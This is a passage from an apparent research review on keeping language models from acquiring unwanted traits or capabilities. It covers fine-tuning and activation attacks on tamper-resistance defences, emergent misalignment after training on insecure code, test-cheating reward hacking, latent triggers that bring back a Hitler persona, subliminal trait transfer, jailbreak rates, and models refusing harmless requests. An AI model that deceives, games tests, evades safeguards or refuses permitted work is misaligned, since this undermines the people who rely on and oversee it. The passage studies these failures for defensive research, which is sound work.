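Kemou Li and colleagues' definition covers every attack in a class, but their experiments used one procedure, ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, with the learning rate fixed in advance for each model. An attacker can try many settings and keep the best result. TAR's uneven record against methods not simulated in its training suggests that resistance to one kind of fine-tuning may not extend to others. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could also reset part of a treated network. This would lose some of the benefit of pretraining, but nobody has measured how much would be lost in a model treated with gradient sealing. Gradient sealing also depends on text that resembles the attacker's, and Kemou Li and colleagues say a developer facing a broader range of attack data may need a more varied sample.

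Other attacks involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that defences such as TAR assume an attacker must teach the model harmful knowledge, when pretrained models often already contain it. Using well-known attacks of this kind, they raised defended models' rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

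These attacks are less of a threat when the model has never learned the subject, because a prompt can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. But a prompt can still supply some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a relevant passage, and a defence that only slows changes to the parameters would not prevent a model from using such a passage.

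## Preventing unwanted traits during fine-tuning

TAR and gradient sealing defend against fine-tuning by other people. A developer's own fine-tuning can also add unwanted traits, and these are often dispositions rather than capabilities. For example, a model that could already write flattery may start flattering its users by default.

Choosing data carefully helps less against dispositions, because a model can acquire a trait from text that never describes it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small open model, on maths conversations in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised it. The user's answer was always correct, but the training still made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

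### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more alarming case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for or been warned about. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which narrow training on one bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

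*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) gives the main figure as 20% misaligned answers, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The 20% comes from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control experiments help to explain the effect. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure answers but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request explains the answer without assuming that the assistant is malicious. A filter applied only to the answers could not have distinguished the harmful data set from the one with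 legitimate requests.

Training data with no harmful content can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found some in GPT-4.1 after training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models may still become misaligned when trained on other data. They cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on medical data.

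They also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its answers to general questions were still about as good as those of a copy trained on secure code. Stopping there is the simplest prevention method. However, they chose the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment as each stopping point, so some misalignment could remain. When given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

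### Adding the trait's direction

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), gives the model the unwanted trait during training so that its parameters don't have to supply it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of why such defences work, sets out the procedure:

1. A language model answers a set of questions while showing the trait, and another set of answers shows its opposite.
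2. The developer runs the model that is to be trained on both sets and averages its activations at each layer.
3. Subtracting one average from the other gives the persona vector, v = h̄_trait − h̄_opposite, where h̄ is an average activation.
4. During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activations at a middle layer. After training, the developer stops adding it.

Developers can also subtract the vector from a finished model's activations whenever it runs. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Chen and Arditi preferred to add the vector during training because this preserved more of the model's abilities.

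A one-parameter model shows why adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the model gives a flattering reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g sets its tendency to flatter. If g starts at −2, the probability is 0.12. The next training example contains a flattering reply, so the gradient is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88. With a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary step raises g to −1.56 and the probability to 0.17.

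Now suppose the developer adds 4 to g whenever the model computes a probability during training. With the 4 added, the model already gives the flattering reply a probability of 0.88, so the gradient is only −0.12 and g rises to −1.94. When the developer then removes the 4, the probability of flattery is 0.13, almost the same as before training.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports an independent test in which persona vectors cut general misalignment by about 95%. Computing a vector took less than one GPU-hour. KL regularization, which penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities, reduced misalignment about as much but stopped the model from learning difficult tasks whose rules differed sharply from what it already knew.

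### Removing the trait's direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, comes from Casademunt and colleagues (2025) and does the opposite. The developer identifies directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. If v is such a direction, with length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v) × v

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and its first number represents flattery, so v is (1, 0). CAFT changes the activation to (0, 4), while preventative steering with a strength of 5 changes it to (8, 4).

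In the one-parameter model, removing the direction gives the later layers 0 instead of g, so the probability of flattery is 0.5 whatever g is. The model still predicts the flattering reply badly, but changing g wouldn't improve the prediction, so the gradient for g is zero and g stays at −2.

Adding the direction and removing it can therefore both protect g. Steering adds the direction, which leaves little error for training to correct. CAFT removes it, so the error remains but training can't correct it by changing g. In a real network, the small error left by steering may still move g over thousands of steps, and the large error left by CAFT may push other parameters to learn the trait in a way that doesn't use the removed direction.

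Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its creators tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. They also report that, for a given reduction in misalignment, it kept more of the wanted skill than early stopping did. But CAFT takes much more preparation, because it requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to decide which of the autoencoder's features represent the unwanted concept.

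### Asking for the trait

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. The developer edits the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, keeps the answers unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. After training, the developer prompts the model without the instruction. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. developed the method at about the same time.

Tan and colleagues first tested inoculation on two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both traits and showed them in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish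 also weakened its use of capitals, but the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B did not have this side effect.

One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on each of three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

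The instruction works only if it describes the trait. Tan and colleagues reduced misalignment with an instruction stating that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Their explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. A model that has just read that it is malicious assigns insecure code a higher probability, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

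Wichers and colleagues tested whether the model still learns the skill the developer wants. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for this cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four instructions tested, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because cheating solutions still teach correct Python syntax.

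They also looked for a way to choose the instruction. In four tests, instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" did much worse.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat for rewards, in a reinforcement learning setup similar to Anthropic's own.

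### Traits that come back

An inoculated model has still trained on the unwanted behaviour, and the instruction gives it a cue to associate with that behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a suitable prompt could bring inoculated traits back, so they distinguish their method from unlearning. Even the prompt "You write secure code" brought back some broad misalignment. Conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues used with "good" and "bad" markers, has the same weakness.

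Dubiński and colleagues studied this more closely with a data set from earlier work. Among 3,000 ordinary examples, it includes 90 questions with harmless-looking personal answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all ask for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that asked for that format.

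Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of the model with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this suppressed the Hitler persona when the test prompt contained no such instruction. When the instruction was restored, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time, far more often than the copies trained without inoculation. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. There is no reliable way yet to predict which wording will leave a trigger.

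Mixing harmful data with harmless data can also leave triggers for misaligned behaviour. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who tests such a model only on ordinary questions could easily miss the problem. The risk is relevant to defences because *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* ranks a form of mixing, with carefully selected safety data, as the best one.

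Anthropic's better results may partly reflect how it trains. Its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these conditions using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's, the original inoculation prompt triggered misalignment about 12% of the time, down from 22%, and the milder prompts stopped triggering it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate of triggered misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for a small part of the drop.

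Later experiments in 2026 found the same problem in other settings. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned at an earlier stage of training to connect bad behaviour with a special "quarantine" token. Cues resembling the instruction used in later fine-tuning raised misalignment, and so, often, did telling the model that it was not in quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find triggers in advance. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were close to those of the inoculation prompt.

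One proposed remedy is to replace the typed instruction with a new token whose meaning the model learns, so that no ordinary text has the same effect. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), none of 1,040 typed prompts put Qwen in the same internal state as the new token. The method reduced cheating on programming tests in two of three models, but it failed on tasks involving flattery and toxic replies. It would also protect open-weight models less well, because users can change the activations directly.

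### Naming the trait in advance

All three interventions require the developer to know which trait to prevent. The description of the trait can be fairly loose, as the single instruction about malice showed. Tan and colleagues also blocked a hidden trigger in poisoned data without knowing what the trigger was, using an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token". But few developers would think to guard against malice before training a model on musical tastes.

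One option is to inoculate routinely, whether or not the data looks suspicious. Wichers and colleagues added inoculation prompts to data without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks they were teaching. But inoculation made a model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions in general. In two of the six models they tested on data with the unwanted behaviour, it also made the model more willing to produce that behaviour on request.

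Inoculating only the suspicious examples avoids some of these drawbacks but requires finding those examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that average leakage of the unwanted trait rose at every tested rate of missed examples, and rose further as that rate increased.

Preventative steering has been tested less for side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* notes that steering a finished model can weaken its refusals even when it changes the target trait as intended, and that earlier work on preventative steering, which is applied during training, had not checked for this.

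### Keeping the wanted trait

A method that prevented emergent misalignment by stopping all learning would be useless, so *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on nine data sets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the assistant gave, in French, reckless advice about extreme sports. The wanted trait was answering in French on every subject, and the unwanted trait was broad misalignment.

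Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering balanced these two goals better than CAFT did, and KL regularization did worst, though results varied widely between data sets. CAFT's result fits the idea that a model can learn the trait by another route, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

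Riché and colleagues also proposed a method that uses two LoRA adapters. They train the first on examples of the unwanted trait alone, attach it to the model, freeze it, and then train the second on the mixed data. Before release, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The first adapter serves the same purpose as the instruction or the persona vector, and deleting it resembles the last step of localization.

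Using adapters removes one limit on inoculation prompting, which can't work if the model is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction. In the clearest test, Riché and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on French written in a cipher it didn't know, and wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. Asking for the cipher in the prompt didn't help, since the model couldn't produce it. With the adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

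The cipher experiment is closer than the others to preventing a capability, but the capability was weak. Even without a defence, the model's enciphered French scored only a little above 0.20 out of 1 after 50,000 examples. To use this method to stop a model from learning virology, a developer would also have to train an adapter on virology first and keep that adapter from leaking.

The researchers found no triggers left by the simplest version of the adapter, either with their own prompts or with an automated search. This is encouraging, since the adapter is no longer there to act as a cue, but the search covered only two of the data sets. The simplest version also kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two modified versions kept more of it but left more triggers. The averages are too uncertain to show how much better any version is than the older methods.

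### A trait carried by numbers

Filtering out examples that show a trait can fail to stop a model from acquiring it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

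A filter that looks for text about cats couldn't catch this, because the training data contains none. The trait seems to be transmitted through small differences between the numbers the teacher generates and those the student would have generated. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in which the effect disappeared when the training loss excluded the positions where the two models' predictions differed.

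The effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how many independent directions the added weights can change. With a teacher that favored wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. When they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. At rank 32, leaving the system prompt out at test time reduced the share of answers mentioning wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

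These conditions are not unusual, though, since many developers fine-tune with LoRA and keep the same default system prompt afterward. Cloud, Le and colleagues also saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting can reduce the transmission, but the developer would have to know which trait to name and couldn't tell from the numbers.

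## Separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge

A developer who wants to keep a model from learning something has to decide which text teaches it. This is difficult in much of biology and computer security, where the same knowledge can be useful or harmful. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use. A description of the mutations that let a virus escape antibodies helps a vaccine designer, but it could also help someone who wants to defeat the vaccine. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

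Existing filters already remove some useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for hazardous biology with a word list that included "inactivated vaccine", so their strong filter also discarded pages about immunizing people.

### Which objections carry over to prevention

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot fully address dangerous capabilities because of dual use. They rank what a developer might want to remove by how hard it is to trace back to the training data. Particular examples are the easiest to trace, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents, then knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts. The hardest are abilities that come from combining basic skills, such as language comprehension and reasoning, because the model did not learn them from any identifiable set of examples.

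Security professionals need detailed information about vulnerabilities, but the same information is dangerous in an attacker's hands. No filter can determine from the text who will later ask the model about it. Prevention is therefore even blunter than a safeguard on a running system, which can at least take account of who the user is.

The point about combined skills carries over too, because filtering leaves in place the harmless knowledge that a model might recombine.

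Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that doesn't understand security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations, such as in code it writes. This should be at least as true of a model that never learned about the flaws as of one that unlearned them. The researchers don't measure the effect, but it would be easy enough to test by counting the flaws in code from models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

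Other parts of the argument apply only to finished models. Post-hoc unlearning changes parameters that wanted and unwanted knowledge share, and each round degrades the model a little more. Filtering avoids both problems because it never edits a trained network. Suppression during pretraining only partly avoids them, because its reverse steps also change shared parameters.

### What removing medicine costs biology

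The best measurements of entanglement come from experiments that try to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. The table uses results from Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. It shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers, compared with a model trained on all the data. The last column divides the rise in loss for medicine by the rise for biology, so a higher number means a more selective method.

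| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medicine ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 6.9 |

With both document filtering and token removal, the loss in biology rose about a third as much as the loss in medicine. Token removal damaged biology more, but it also removed much more medical knowledge. Subjects less related to medicine were barely affected.

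DETER, which trains against medical text during pretraining, looks the most selective, but the smallest DETER model had a ratio of only 3.9, so this advantage may need a larger model. RMU's ratio overstates its selectivity, because much of the medical loss that RMU adds disappears after a little fine-tuning.

Some loss of biology knowledge is probably unavoidable, because medical pages also teach physiology and genetics, and even a perfectly precise filter would remove that material. The rest comes from imprecise filtering, since more than half of what Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed was not medical. Their results don't show how much each cause contributed.

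These figures still understate the problem of dual use. Although medicine and biology are closely related, a reader can assign most sentences to one or the other. Dual-use knowledge can't be divided this way because legitimate and malicious users rely on the same facts. If one of these models gives a vaccine researcher a worse answer about antibodies, that answer counts as a success in the medicine column. The table therefore doesn't show how much legitimate users of the target domain lose.

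### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model can still answer questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, gave social media as the cause of botulism. Declining to answer would be safer, but the model would have to recognise questions about the filtered subject, and one might expect this to be hard for a model that wasn't trained on it.

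Rathi and Radford first tested only whether the models could recognize medical text. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to label tokens as medical or non-medical. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The researchers then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions. The training data paired health questions that people commonly search for with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary requests with ordinary answers. A model that generalized correctly would refuse new health questions and answer everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which responses were refusals, and they repeated the training with three random seeds.

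The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which saw medical words in its training text but was not trained to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which requests to refuse.

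When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, token removal still worked much better than document filtering, but the document-filtered model did better than before and rarely refused ordinary requests. Its failure with full-sentence refusals may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of learning to write them.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to control

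Work on offensive language had suggested that a model needs to see bad material to be steered away from it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately adding toxic text to pretraining data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

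Training on more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic before any further treatment. The researchers then tried to control the models with a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They also used steering, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity each time it runs.

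The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored automatically from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about social groups. Loss is measured on general web text, so an increase means the model has lost ability.

| Control | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
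| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The models trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean models but ended up less toxic under every kind of control. Weak steering of the 4chan model produced less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model, and it reduced general ability much less. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was under two points, which could be chance. The advantage under steering shrank once the share of toxic text passed 10%.

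Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and bluntness has the direction (0.8, 0.6). The entanglement is 0.8, and moving an activation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from bluntness. If bluntness had the direction (0.1, 0.995), the same step would move it only 0.1 units. In a very small network trained on artificial sequences, the researchers found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it. In Olmo-1B they had less direct evidence, which was that probes for toxicity became more accurate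 after training on 4chan.

They also report that pretraining on toxic data helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model pretrained on toxic data. With 200 prompts, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

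Steering also works only while it is applied. A company that runs the model itself can make sure of that. With an open-weight release, however, the method comes close to doing the opposite of prevention, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering and use the more toxic underlying model.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar words used badly

Rathi and Radford argue that the two results don't conflict. A model that has never trained on medical words can refuse medical questions by distinguishing unfamiliar text from familiar text. This doesn't work for toxicity, because a model trained only on polite text has still encountered nearly all the words in an insult. It has to identify the insult from how the writer uses those words, which takes some knowledge of insults.

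If this account is correct and a filtered model recognises medicine only as unfamiliar text, it should be poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, because both are equally unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this with probes on models of 61 million parameters, using papers on neurology and on infectious disease. All the models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

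The prediction held, which supports the explanation. However, the models tested were very small, about a thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment, and the result concerns what a probe can read from the activations, not what a model refuses. The half of the explanation about toxicity remains untested. Also, one research team counted refusals while the other scored the tone of ordinary continuations, so part of the apparent conflict may come from comparing knowledge of a subject with a disposition to be rude.

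The explanation may also account for the poor result with document filtering. Many pages that remain after filtering mention illness in passing, so the model sees medical words too often to treat them as unfamiliar but learns too little to recognise the subject properly. This is a guess, but it fits the order of the results better than the idea that less knowledge always makes refusal harder.

The probe result is discouraging for dual-use knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the domain it removes. A developer can train a filtered model to refuse the whole domain, but probably can't train it to help with vaccine storage while refusing to help make a virus more transmissible. If the hazardous part is small and the surrounding subject stays in the training data, the model will have learned many of the words in a dangerous question, and recognising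 the question becomes more like recognising an insult.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers already do some basic form of filtering for safety, and they cite documents from OpenAI, Google (for its open Gemma models) and Meta. It is much harder to find out how well the filtering works in these products.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 117 billion parameters. Its pretraining section has one sentence on data filtering, which says that OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o. The section doesn't give the share of text removed, the filters' error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model, all of which O'Brien and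 colleagues published.

On HealthBench, a test built from realistic medical conversations, the larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6% at its highest reasoning setting, close to OpenAI's o3 and well above GPT-4o. So a model trained with a filter aimed at biological weapons can still have strong medical ability, at a scale far beyond the academic experiments. How much the filter weakened the model is unknown, because OpenAI didn't release an unfiltered version.

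In a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI also cut several biology-related data sets by about half for gpt-oss. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They conclude that this kind of filtering was not an easy way to limit the model's ability in biology.

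The comparison probably tests the effect of halving the data sets, not of filtering out hazardous text, because OpenAI's documents on o4-mini are among those that Rathi and Radford cite for safety filtering. Halving is also a mild change. If loss falls with the amount of text as a power law with an exponent of 0.05 (an illustrative value), half as much text raises loss by only about 3.5%. The two models also differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, any of which could hide a small effect.

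Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But the same result would appear if the model had already learned most of the biology.

Anthropic has published more about its methods, but outsiders can learn little from its filtering experiment about the data used to train any released Claude model. For now, they rely mostly on the developer's statements to know what was excluded from a commercial model's training data.

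### Limits that ignore context

If a text has both good and bad uses, a developer might prefer to leave the knowledge in and train the model to judge each request. *Position*, the 2026 paper that sorts controls into three layers, argues against relying on this. It distinguishes capability control from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an explanation that suits a classroom may be inappropriate elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as the paper defines it, sets limits that hold in every context. For example, the model should be unable to give anyone detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

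The paper also conjectures that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people attribute to alignment. Its example is models that refuse harmless requests because of safety limits, not because they can't follow instructions. This is plausible, but as the paper acknowledges, developers usually train for capability control and alignment at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each one reduces performance.

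The distinction between harmful and useful knowledge is most convincing for requests that have no legitimate purpose. It is harder to apply before training, because developers must filter what the model reads based on a limit on what it does. For example, forbidding guidance on making pathogens more lethal doesn't settle whether the model may read about how viruses escape antibodies. The paper lists dual use among its open problems.

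Rathi and Radford acknowledge the same difficulty. They write that, for dual-use information, developers care more about what users can get out of a model than about what it knows, and that filters are hard to get right. They still consider filtering the safer choice as long as safeguards added after training are so easy to remove, and they recommend using both.

### A public version and a vetted version

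Another way to account for context is to give different people different models. Barez and colleagues call for access controls that would let a security professional get information that the public can't. A company could publish a filtered model and keep a complete one on its own servers for vetted users. It could produce the complete model with a routing method such as GRAM or by later training the filtered model on the missing material.

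Rathi and Radford expect this later training to be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The developer's advantage comes from already having a collection of the right documents. In medicine, the subject Rathi and Radford studied, an attacker can download one. The training itself is then cheap for anyone. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, fine-tuning on about 230,000 tokens of medical papers brought a billion-parameter model trained with token removal back to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The developer's advantage could be much larger for a narrow and dangerous subject.

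Keeping two versions of the model also brings back some of the risks that prevention was meant to avoid. Someone could steal the complete version, and the developer has to decide whom to trust with it.

Vetting also works only while the complete model stays on the company's servers, which excludes people who need to run a model themselves. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI suggests that open models may matter most in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. A clinic that can't send patient records to servers in another country would have to use the filtered version, and if the developer had filtered out material on infectious disease broadly, the clinic would lose some of the knowledge it needs most.

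## How reliable the evidence of prevention is

Withholding material on infectious disease certainly deprives a model of some useful knowledge. It is less certain to prevent an unwanted capability, because nobody can directly observe that a model lacks one. Researchers infer the absence from exam scores, loss on text, and the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the capability. Each of these measures can mislead, and two published figures for the amount of fine-tuning needed after document filtering differ by a factor of about 900.

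### Right answers without the knowledge

A model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam depends partly on its skill at taking multiple-choice exams. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, probably because question writers word the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. A tester could mistake this skill for hazardous knowledge and wrongly conclude that prevention had failed.

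O'Brien and colleagues made their "robust" set of WMDP questions by dropping those that three larger models could all answer from the options alone. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, and the other two about half the time. Memorization can't explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. On the dropped questions, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%, while both scored about 34% on the robust set.

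This correction misses some guessable questions, because a question stays in the robust set if even one of the three models failed on it. It also drops some questions that do test knowledge. One of these asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses. Only one of the four answers is true of those viruses, so a model that knows some virology can pick it without seeing the question.

The cloze test, which scores each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question, goes further by never showing the options together. O'Brien and colleagues first removed 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers, which left 1,076. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the score divides by length:

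score = ln p(answer) / length

Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The first answer is more probable as a whole (0.1 against about 0.026), but the second has the higher average log-probability per token (−0.92 against −1.15), so it counts as the model's choice.

The filtered models scored about 25% on this test, but it is hard for other models too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full set of questions but only 46.3% on the cloze set, and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3%, about 11 points above guessing. With 1,076 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the weakly filtered model's 26.8% is consistent with it keeping anywhere from none to more than a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

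Shortcuts can also distort the results of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues searched for activation changes that would make the filtered models answer correctly, and succeeded on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. They suspect that the changes gave the models a general trick for choosing between options. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the models had hidden knowledge of biology.

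### Loss that is too high for ignorance

Measuring loss on text requires no questions, and it gives a usable signal even in models too small to pass any exam. Rathi and Radford caution that it makes methods such as loss masking look more effective than they are, because those methods act on the loss directly. So they also tested their largest models on exams and written answers.

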